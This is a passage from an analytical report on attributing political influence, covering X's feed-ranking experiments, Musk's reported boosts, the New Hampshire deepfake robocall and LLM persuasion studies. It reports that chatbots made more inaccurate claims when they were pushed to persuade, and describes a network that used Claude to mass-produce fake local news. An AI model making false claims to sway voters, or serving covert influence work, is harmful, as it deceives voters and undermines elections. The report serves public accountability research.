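At the start, 76 per cent of participants used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one. The random assignment therefore produced two experiments. Some people who began on the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and some who began on the ranked feed switched it off, while the rest stayed on the feed they started with. The table gives the raw results in per cent.

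| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
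| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved participants' opinions to the right. They gave more priority to inflation, immigration and crime, the issues that Republicans consider important. They were more likely to reject the investigations into Trump and less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. This effect is small, but it came from seven weeks of ordinary use. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on any of these opinions.

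Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The result for switching the algorithmic feed on is based on the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed.

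### Why switching the algorithm off changed nothing

Gauthier and colleagues point to the accounts people follow to explain why turning the ranked feed on moved users to the right but turning it off did not move them back. Among the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed, those who had turned the ranked feed on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Posts from these accounts still appear when a user returns to the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed on the chronological setting. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may therefore see little change in the accounts that matter to her when she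 turns it off.

Another explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed respond differently to new material. They were slightly older, better educated and more frequent users of X. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such characteristics, but acknowledge they cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

The asymmetry also changes how to read the largest earlier experiment. During the 2020 United States election, Guess and other academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. The change altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but it had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. The experiment only tested switching ranking off, which had no detectable effect on political attitudes on X either,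 so it doesn't establish that feed ranking has little political influence, as many readers concluded. Nobody has yet shown whether switching ranking on would have changed political opinions on Facebook.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed how much people saw of one kind of post instead of changing the whole ranking. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that re-ordered their X feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or similar attitudes. After three days without changes, the extension spent seven days moving such posts down for some participants and adding more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt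 about two points warmer towards the other party than a control group, and people who saw more felt about two and a half points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party.

The researchers created this ranking themselves, so the experiment shows what somebody who controls a feed could achieve, not what X intends or does. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, and the changes had no measurable effect on how much people used the platform or how often they liked or reposted posts. An owner with a political aim might therefore be able to pursue it without a visible loss of engagement.

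### What the experiment says about motive

Gauthier and colleagues compared ranking with no ranking and did not set out to test why the ranking favours conservative posts. Their experiment would have produced the same figures whether somebody had ordered the tilt or it was a by-product of engagement optimisation. They note that the experiment took place about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and that Huszár and colleagues had found a similar tilt under other owners. In discussing the limits of their results, they write that the effects "depend on the platform owner's preferences", but this is an assumption about how far the results apply to other platforms and periods, which the experiment did not test.

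Some participants ran an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had on average 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Ranking raised the share of entertainment posts by 9.1 percentage points, more than that of any political category, and cut the share of posts from news outlets by more than half. It promoted liberal and conservative activists about equally, by 3.1 and 2.8 points. These results would be expected from a system that optimises for engagement. Across all posts, however, conservative content gained 2.9 points and liberal content only 1.0. Engagement could explain that difference too, but only if conservative posts drew more reactions. Checking this requires comparing left- and right-leaning posts with the same predicted reactions, and X does not share its predictions.

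### Who gained and lost visibility

Audits of individual accounts come closer to that comparison. The earliest under Musk, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), covers the midterm elections of November 2022, days after the takeover. The study used 18 automated accounts that followed other users but never liked, replied or posted. Twice a day from 2 to 25 November, the accounts collected the first 50 tweets from their ranked and chronological feeds. The researchers scored the users who posted the tweets from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

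Ranking moved the average author 0.12 points to the right. The choice of whom to follow mattered far more, as the feeds of accounts with right-leaning networks were 1.54 points further right than those of accounts with left-leaning networks. Ranking also doubled the share of sessions in which accounts with right-leaning networks saw a tweet connected to an election rumour, from 14 to 28 per cent. The accounts never reacted to anything, so the shift cannot have come from their own clicks, but it could have come from the reactions of other users, which the ranking also takes into account. The timing fits a tilt that predated Musk better than one he introduced, as he had owned the company for less than a week when the audit began.

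In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the two sets of feeds described in the previous section. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to examine which accounts gained from ranking. The researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones and counted how many people saw each account in each feed. Right-leaning accounts gained viewers from ranking and left-leaning accounts lost them, regardless of the viewer's party. In Democrats' ranked feeds, right-leaning accounts appeared about twice as often as expected from the accounts those Democrats followed.

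Efstratiou and colleagues then estimated the effect of each account characteristic while holding the others constant. Accounts gained viewers if they posted "agitating" tweets, which stir up conflict. They gained most if Musk had replied to them or retweeted them since buying the company. Once the researchers controlled for these factors and verification, being right-leaning no longer brought any advantage. Agitating tweets made up 30 per cent of the average right-leaning account's tweets, compared with 22 per cent for left-leaning accounts and 12 per cent for neutral ones. The researchers conclude that the ranking probably favoured these accounts for their behaviour rather than their politics.

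This is the best evidence for the engagement explanation after the takeover, but it has two weaknesses. First, left-leaning accounts still lost viewers relative to neutral ones after all the adjustments. Conflict and Musk's attention may explain why the right gained, but they don't explain the whole gap between left and right.

The second concerns Musk's attention, which favoured the right. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the analysis, about twice the number expected if he had paid equal attention to all sides, and with 28 left-leaning ones, about half the number expected. Adjusting for his attention excludes one way an owner's politics might reach users. If a reply from the most prominent account on the platform brings other accounts more viewers, Musk can tilt the feed simply by using X. Efstratiou and colleagues also caution that their results do not establish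 causes, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already becoming popular.

Later and broader audits give a mixed picture. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's *Auditing political exposure bias* (2025) describes a six-week test with 120 automated accounts during the 2024 presidential election. The ranking concentrated attention on a few very popular users, whatever the test account's political leaning. According to Efstratiou and colleagues, right-leaning accounts gained most from being shown to people who did not follow them. But *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that for far-left participants, ranking increased the reach of the far-left accounts they followed by about 22 per cent. A feed that shows left-wing users more left-wing posts is adapting to its users, as expected from engagement ranking, but the owner could also be intervening.

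### Boosts to Musk's own posts

The most specific claim of interference concerns Musk's own reach. In February 2023, President Joe Biden's post about the Super Bowl did better than Musk's. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, citing insiders and internal documents, reports that Musk then ordered major changes to the ranking, and that his cousin James Musk messaged engineers at 2:36 a.m. to ask for urgent help. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, which relays Platformer's reporting, adds that the company later reduced the boost to Musk's posts but did not remove it. On 17 February, Musk called the claim false, citing his likes and views over six months, and mentioned a bug that had briefly affected the platform.

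Milli and colleagues happened to collect their feeds between 11 and 27 February, and found that ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. In the matched sample of 376 people that Efstratiou and colleagues drew from these data, 94 saw Musk in their chronological feeds and 179 in their ranked feeds. For Biden's official account, the number fell from 74 to 68. This pattern is consistent with a boost to Musk's account. An ordinary engagement formula might also have favoured him, since he was the account that most participants followed, but that explanation would still have to account for why Biden's, the second most widely seen account, gained nothing.

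Time-series studies test whether reach jumps at a particular date. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) models how Musk and Biden attracted new users around 13 February 2023, when Musk announced changes to the ranking. The number of new users quoting Musk rose steeply, without a matching rise in the probability that people would interact with his posts. This suggests that more people were seeing his posts rather than finding them more interesting. The pattern is consistent with a boost for Musk's account alone, but also with a general change that favoured large accounts.

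The Australian media researchers Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined a second jump, in July 2024. They compared Musk's posts with those of prominent political accounts on both sides, before and after he endorsed Trump on 13 July. Views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent and views of the others by 57 per cent. His advantage in reposts and likes was smaller. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than left-leaning ones.

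The date is suggestive, but it is also the study's main problem. A gunman tried to kill Trump on 13 July, and political interest surged. Musk's endorsement was itself news, which gave people a reason to look at his posts that did not apply to the comparison accounts. A jump in views that day would have been likely even without a change to the ranking. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody can know for certain without access to the company's systems, and Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* describes the findings as preliminary.

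If Platformer's account is correct, Musk has interfered with the ranking at least once. He reportedly did so because a president's post had outperformed his, which suggests he wanted attention more than he wanted to influence an election. That matters for judging his intent, but less for the effect on users, because boosting a politically active owner's posts also spreads his politics.

### What the published code shows

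Twitter published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The code contained labels that marked whether a user was a Democrat or a Republican, and whether Musk had written a tweet. Efstratiou and colleagues think engineers probably used these labels for testing and monitoring. Such labels do not raise anyone's score, but they would let staff see how each change to the ranking affected the two parties and Musk. If staff used them this way, the company could have noticed a partisan effect and could not easily claim otherwise.

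Researchers disagree about how much the code can show. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) credits the release with making the ranking publicly auditable. Duskin and colleagues are more sceptical, because what the code does depends on events and on who follows whom, and it contains neither. Their view seems right for the question of interference. The formula that X released in January 2026 has no term for political party, which rules out the crudest kind of bias if the live system runs the same code. But someone could still favour one side through the model's training data, its weights, or a separate list of accounts to promote or hide, without changing the published files.

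### The French criminal investigation

French prosecutors are using legal means to try to establish what researchers cannot. Members of parliament filed complaints about X's algorithm in January 2025, and the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation. In July, X denied the allegations and called the case politically motivated. Morales (2026) reports in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X* that by early February 2026, investigators had searched the company's French offices and summoned Musk to testify in April. By then the case covered the spread of illegal content as well as alleged bias in the algorithm.

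Musk did not appear on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that on 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation. In French law this makes someone a suspect, but it is not a finding of guilt and does not always lead to a trial. If those named do not come when the judges summon them, a warrant can also place them under formal investigation.

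The dispute has since become part of French politics. The Greek news site Enikos reports in *Γαλλία* (2026) that Musk declared his support for the far-right leader Marine Le Pen in mid-July. In August, the Green presidential candidate Marine Tondelier proposed suspending platforms such as X before elections if the authorities detect foreign interference, and Musk accused her of treason. A vice-president of Le Pen's party replied to critics that Musk was merely giving his opinion. That reply has some merit on the question of ranking, because a public endorsement shows which side Musk prefers but doesn't show that he has altered anyone's feed.

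In a book announced for 2 September, Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, again called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). Her call suggests that the judges had not yet taken that step by late August. No court has ruled on whether anyone at X manipulated the ranking, so the case does not yet favour any of the three explanations. The case matters for attribution because judges can demand documents that a company would never give to a university.

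### Evidence that would decide the question

A complete log of changes to the ranking, with dates and authors, would be the most useful single record. Researchers now infer changes from jumps in the data, but several things often happen at once. Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022, and the company launched paid verification on 9 November. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) uses a public list of about 138,000 accounts that bought verification in the first days to separate the effects of the two events. No such list exists for most changes. With a log, researchers could check whether anyone altered the ranking in the week of 13 July 2024. If nobody did, the jump in Musk's views must have come from public interest or from changes that the system learned by itself.

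Logs also matter for experiments that seem complete. The Meta study found less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but Duskin and colleagues point out that this may only be because Facebook had introduced a temporary measure around the election. Gauthier and colleagues warn that X could have changed its algorithm during their seven-week experiment without their knowledge.

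Researchers cannot tell what a change did from its date alone. They would need the company's own tests from before and after the change, or access to the live system. With access, they could run the ranking on the same users and posts with and without the change, and count how many left- and right-leaning posts reach the top. Any difference could not then come from a change in the mix of users or posts. They could also compare left- and right-leaning posts for which the system predicts equal reactions. If the right-leaning ones still rank higher, engagement cannot be the whole explanation.

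Even this would leave the motive open, since a programmer can introduce a partisan rule by mistake. Internal messages are the best evidence of what people wanted, but their meaning can depend on context. The message that Platformer obtained was a request for help with "debugging an issue with engagement across the platform". Its wording describes a technical fault that affected everybody, and it suggests a favour to the owner only when read with the insiders' account of what had happened to his Super Bowl post.

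The previous section discussed records of how managers responded to test results. These records would be most revealing if a test showed that a change favoured the right without increasing engagement, because managers who then adopted the change could not give engagement as the reason.

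## Political campaigns that use generative models

A campaign that pays for messages wants its side to win or the other side to lose. Its objective is rarely in doubt, whereas researchers can argue over whether X's owner wants his feed to lean right. When a campaign uses a generative model, it is harder to establish who chose the words and pictures and whether anyone checked them before voters saw them.

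### From the brief to the voter

A message like the hospital claim passes through six steps between the sponsor and the voter. At each step, someone decides part of the goal or the means, and the step may leave a record that an investigator can use.

| Step | Who acts | What they settle | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Sponsor | The goal, such as defeating a candidate | Contracts, emails |
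| Plan | Consultant | Target groups, themes, and how much to leave to a model | Strategy papers, invoices |
| Instruction | Campaign or consultant, as deployer | The side to argue for, and any limits on the means | System prompt, training examples |
| Output | Model | Any wording, images or factual claims that the instruction left open | Logs |
| Approval | Campaign staff, or nobody | Which outputs go out | Sign-offs, or their absence |
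| Delivery | Broadcaster, platform or telephone carrier | Who receives the message | Advertising libraries, call records |

The instruction can be a system prompt, which is text that a deployer gives a chatbot and users normally do not see. A deployer can also tune a model by training it further on examples of the messages the deployer wants. In both cases, the wording matters for attribution. A model told to "write that Smith voted to close the hospital" supplies only the phrasing, while a model told to "persuade these voters to oppose Smith" also supplies the accusation.

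A campaign can become responsible for a model's methods by approving its messages. Staff who read a false claim and send it anyway have adopted it, even if a model generated it. In a live conversation, nobody can approve a reply before the voter reads it. A campaign gives up still more control if it lets a system keep whichever messages win the most votes, an arrangement that a later section examines.

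### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. The message falsely implied that voting in the primary would prevent them from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had no part in the call. Within weeks, journalists and investigators had traced almost the whole chain of people behind it.

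| Role | Who | Contribution | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | Steve Kramer | Ordered the call and supplied the script | A federal regulator fined him $6 million in September 2024; a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in June 2025 |
| Maker of the audio | Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans | Generated the recording for $150 | Prosecutors did not charge him |
| Voice-cloning company | ElevenLabs | Supplied the software | It suspended the account that had made the recording |
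| Carrier | Lingo Telecom | Put the calls on the telephone network | It agreed to pay $1 million in August 2024 |

Kramer chose the goal of the message and nearly all of the means. The software supplied only the voice, which a skilled impersonator could have done at greater cost. Carpenter would presumably have made a different message if Kramer had wanted one, so the call was an ordered claim in the sense used earlier. Carpenter made the recording but said he had not known how Kramer would use it, which affects how much blame he deserves.

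The sponsor is the easiest role to misidentify. Kramer had been working for Dean Phillips, a congressman who was running against Biden in the primary. An investigator who considered only who stood to gain, or who had been paying Kramer, would have named Phillips. Phillips's campaign condemned the call and denied knowing about it, and Kramer said he had acted on his own. By that account, he was the sponsor and deployer as well as the consultant.

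Kramer also said that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. Even if that was his ultimate aim, he pursued it by giving voters a false reason to stay at home, in a voice they would trust. Any warning depended on this deception, which is intentional hidden influence under Susser and colleagues' definition.

The penalties concerned the telephone number more than the voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, fined Kramer for disguising where the calls came from. It accused Lingo of giving the calls the highest level of assurance that the caller was entitled to use the number, without checking. Kramer was acquitted in a criminal trial, where his lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not recognised it. He had admitted that he was behind the call, and the acquittal does not cast doubt on that.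 It shows that someone can plainly cause a deception, and intend it, without a jury finding that he committed the crimes charged.

### Experiments in which researchers set the goal

A person wrote the script for the robocall. Three large studies tested what happens when a model is told only which side to argue for and must find the arguments itself. The researchers acted as the sponsor, so the goal of each conversation is known exactly.

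In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. They varied the size of the model, its instructions, its use of personal information and its post-training, which is the training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text. Some of the post-training aimed explicitly at persuasion.

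Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and prompting by as much as 27 per cent. If a conversation normally moved people 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51 per cent increase would move them about 15. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which worried many commentators after the Cambridge Analytica affair, had a smaller effect than either. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

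Given these results, whoever tunes and instructs a model bears more of the responsibility for how persuasive it is. A campaign with a modest budget may not be able to train a large model, but it can write a prompt and may be able to tune a model that someone else has released.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in the weeks before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, with about 2,300, 1,500 and 2,100 participants respectively. Participants had a short conversation with a model that advocated one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved around 10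 points.

Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those usually observed from video advertisements. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a summary of the same paper. The 3.9-point shift is in how people rate two candidates, and most will have moved from strong to slightly weaker support for the same person, so it does not mean that 3.9 per cent of them changed their vote. Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

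Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from other experiments is risky because the participants and settings differ. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares the two directly. In August 2025, the researchers assigned 12,988 people to one of two issues. On immigration, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower in-state college fees. Others discussed the question with one of four chatbots, and a third group watched something unrelated.

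On immigration, the human video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, but a technical fault made the human video appear as a blank page. The researchers instead used an estimate of 5.9 points from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples. The immigration result is therefore the only direct comparison between the video and the chatbots.

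The study compares two quite different experiences. Participants in the chatbot group typically exchanged seven turns and read about 600 words, whereas the video ended within a minute. The comparison can help a campaign learn which tool persuades a willing participant more, but it cannot show whether AI writes better arguments than people do. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the study has no figure for lasting effects.

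*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. It finds that AI is more persuasive in written conversation. A sponsor might therefore choose a model over a human writer for its persuasiveness as well as its lower cost.

### The direction comes from the instruction

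In a second experiment in November 2025, Chen and colleagues had newer models argue against the existing views of 6,157 participants. For example, supporters of a higher minimum wage talked to a chatbot that opposed it. All four models moved people in the assigned direction on both issues. The researchers report one refusal in this experiment, a conversation in which Anthropic's Claude discussed both sides instead, and none in the first.

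Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes the same pattern in the candidate experiments, where pro-Trump bots moved Harris voters towards Trump and pro-Harris bots moved Trump voters towards Harris. As in the counterfactual test set out in the first section, the researchers kept the model but changed the instruction, and the political direction reversed. If a campaign's chatbot argues for a candidate, the direction therefore comes from whoever instructed it, which is a more obvious explanation than the model being biased towards that candidate.

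The strength of the effect depends on more than the instruction. In the November experiment, models moved people by 17 to 26 points when arguing for the two policies, both associated with Democrats, and by 8 to 12 points when arguing against them. The gap could come from a bias in the models or from differences between the two groups of participants, whose existing views determined which argument they heard. Chen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations.

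The choice of model also matters. Across both issues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between, although the margins of error are wide. Developers therefore have some influence over how much a campaign can achieve, even though the campaign decides whom the model supports. Developers could train their models to refuse one-sided political requests, but that would also block ordinary work such as drafting a speech or a leaflet.

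### Falsehoods that nobody requested

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims from their conversations. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, although the researchers never instructed the models to lie. In the most persuasive set-up they tested, around 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with about 16 per cent across all the conversations.

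The likely reason is that the models persuade by producing many relevant facts quickly, and a model that keeps adding facts for one side may run out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both this study and Lin and colleagues', told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth. If this explanation is right, the falsehoods are a by-product of the demand for more information and do little to persuade people.

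A campaign that tells a model to win voters over with facts sets the direction of the message. It also contributes to the message's factual errors, since a different instruction would produce fewer. The developer contributes to those errors too, through the training that determines how often the model gets facts wrong.

The candidate experiments show the developer's part more clearly. Lin and colleagues told their models to be truthful, but the models still made inaccurate claims, and in all three countries those arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more. The deployer gave equivalent instructions for both sides, so the difference must have come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the models' training text. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute it to "imbalances in what the models 'know'". Two rival campaigns could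 therefore give the same instruction to be truthful, and one could still send out more inaccurate claims than the other.

Researchers now disagree about whether pressing a model for facts helps a campaign. Chen and colleagues reused the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which tells the model to rely on information. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0. When the researchers rated the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no significant link with persuasion, while urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, had the strongest link. These are correlations, and a chatbot may urge action mainly on people who already seem to agree, but they suggest that a model need not become less accurate to persuade.

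Since these findings appeared, a campaign can hardly claim that it could not have foreseen that a persuasive chatbot would make false statements. Under Baron's account of manipulation, a campaign that deploys one without testing the chatbot's claims may well be reckless, even if it instructs the chatbot to "be truthful".

### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads. The best count comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a nonpartisan group of academics that tracks political advertising. It published its first tally in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and a much larger one on 4 September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). News organisations reported the later totals.

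| Count | Advertisements | Spending | With an AI disclaimer | From Republican or allied sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% of ads, 83% of spending |
| To 11 October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% | 81% of ads, 88% of spending |
| After the election | nearly 300 | over $187 million | a minority | over 90% of spending |

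The October figures come from NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026), and the number of advertisements in the last row comes from UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending. In reporting the final total, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) applies the 90 per cent to the number of advertisements, while NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) applies it to spending. Spending fits the earlier counts better, because the Republican share of advertisements had hardly changed since September while the Republican share of spending kept rising.

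The $187 million is what sponsors paid to show the advertisements. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), by researchers from the project, explains that the category runs from realistic deepfakes, which show people doing things they never did, to slight improvements in the picture. One Republican candidate for governor of Oklahoma included a disclaimer that did not specify what the AI had done. The total therefore does not measure deception. It is also an undercount, since the researchers depend on disclaimers, press reports, an advertising-data firm and student coders, all of which can miss an unlabelled advertisement with subtle AI effects.

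The same method probably over-represents labelled advertisements, because a disclaimer makes an advertisement easier to find, so the true share with a label may be lower than 27 per cent. More than 30 states had passed some law on AI in political advertising by June, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), but there was no federal requirement. A later section covers what those state laws do.

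A political ad can lack an AI label and still have a known sponsor. Front Line Action, a political committee aligned with the Republican senator Ted Cruz, paid for a video of Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, laughing over a board game with cards that read "Death to America". The video carried an AI disclaimer. The Senate Leadership Fund, which supports Republican candidates, showed the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments in a salon, without a disclaimer. Reporters could name the group that paid in both cases. Without an AI label, viewers may mistake an invented scene for a filmed one, but the label only discloses how the images were made and doesn't identify whose goal they serve.

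A committee's name can also tell viewers very little. Few people in Minnesota probably knew who was behind North Star Dawn PAC, whose advertisement showed a Senate candidate in front of a pile of cash. As with any political advertisement, an investigator needs financial records to identify the people whose money the committee spent.

Nothing in these cases suggests that a model chose the attack. A television advertisement has to be scripted, edited and booked, and the group that pays to air it has every chance to watch it first. Front Line Action later defended its video as "grounded" in El-Sayed's public statements. A sponsor that defends a scene adopts it as its own, including any detail the software added.

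Some deepfakes also mix real and invented material. In March, a National Republican Senatorial Committee video showed James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his old posts. PolitiFact (2026) reports that the posts were real but the footage was fake. IBTimes UK adds that the video included comments he never made. Checking only the quotations would have verified most of the script without revealing that the footage was fake.

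### Conversations with voters

Text messages and chats are harder to observe. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. There is no count of these conversations like the Wesleyan project's.

Human approval of every message becomes impractical when a campaign's chatbots hold many conversations. Chatbots in Chen and colleagues' first experiment wrote a median of 614 words per conversation. At that length, 100,000 conversations would contain about 61 million words from the chatbots. Somebody reading 250 words a minute would need more than 4,000 hours to read them, or about two years of full-time work. A campaign could instead read a sample, block certain subjects or have software check each claim against a list of approved facts. Its prompts and logs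 would show whether it had taken any of these steps.

Complaints about an individual message will also be hard to pursue. A voter who receives a false claim in a private conversation may be the only person who sees it. A rival candidate can't answer it, and a journalist who texts the same number may get a different reply.

### Were the warnings overstated?

Two essays from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argue that many commentators exaggerated when they predicted that AI would flood voters with convincing falsehoods in the 2024 elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined cases from that year's elections around the world and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Most of the deceptive half could have been made without AI at little cost, with a human impersonator or a misleading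 edit. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that producing more misinformation does not mean that people will see more of it, because their attention is limited, and that changing many people's votes is hard by any method.

The robocall supports the first essay, since an impersonator could have recorded it. Although it made headlines around the world, Biden still won the primary comfortably as a write-in candidate. His victory rules out the kind of effect that the most alarming predictions described, though some voters may have stayed home because of the call.

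Later evidence weakens only parts of the argument. The weakest is now the claim that AI persuades no better than existing campaign methods. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion in an earlier study with an older model, but reversed that result with models from 2025. The claim that deepfakes add little to cheap older techniques is also weaker now. An advertising producer quoted by IBTimes UK said one kind of scene costs $200,000 to make with AI and $2 million to film. A crude edit could make the same accusation for less money, but it would not look the same.

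Spending figures show how much campaigns used AI advertisements but give almost no evidence of their effect. Total political advertising passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the AI advertisements in the final count made up less than 3 per cent. Strategists interviewed by NHPR thought the AI advertisements had not swayed voters, and many of the Republicans the advertisements supported lost. The strategists were giving their opinion, and the losses are weak evidence because a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by five without the advertisements. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show the advertisements only in randomly chosen areas and publish the results.

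The persuasion experiments do not refute Simon and Altay's point about attention, because the experiments paid people to take part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign texts 100,000 voters, that 2 per cent of them hold a real conversation, and that each conversation has a 10 per cent chance of changing a vote. The campaign gains 200 votes. An advertisement that all 100,000 see would gain as many if it changed one vote in 500. Whether chatbots are more effective than television therefore depends heavily on how many voters reply, which none of the three studies measures.

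The public record is also thinnest for conversations with generative models, which have the strongest experimental evidence of persuading people. The Wesleyan project covers broadcast television, streaming and digital advertising, which researchers can watch and count. Records of the conversations would be in a campaign's own logs.

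## Tracing a covert campaign to its sponsor

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape opinion that hides who is behind it. The American committees in the previous section put a name, however uninformative, on their advertisements, and Steve Kramer admitted ordering the New Hampshire robocall. The sponsor of an influence operation often hides by paying a contractor, whose name appears on the accounts and invoices instead. Investigators have to work backwards from the posts to the people who produced them, and then to whoever ordered or funded the work. They identify the producers far more often than the sponsor.

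### Three kinds of evidence

Pamment and Smith, in *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), sort the evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes traces such as registration details, shared servers and payments. Behavioural evidence is what the operators do, such as when they post and how their accounts act together. Contextual evidence covers the content and its political setting, including who gains from it. Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adapts this scheme and calls public standards for attribution inconsistent.

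Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company banned an account that had used its Claude models to produce articles for about 70 websites posing as independent local newsrooms. The technical evidence was that the domains had been registered from France within ten weeks and the sites were all run from one shared system. The behavioural evidence included almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which the sites published within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025. Anthropic used such evidence to trace the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency.

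The network published 318 articles about Congo, most of them supporting its government's position. Anthropic suggests that one or more customers with a stake in the conflict may have paid the agency for them, but it couldn't confirm who the customers were and found no evidence that any government directed the work.

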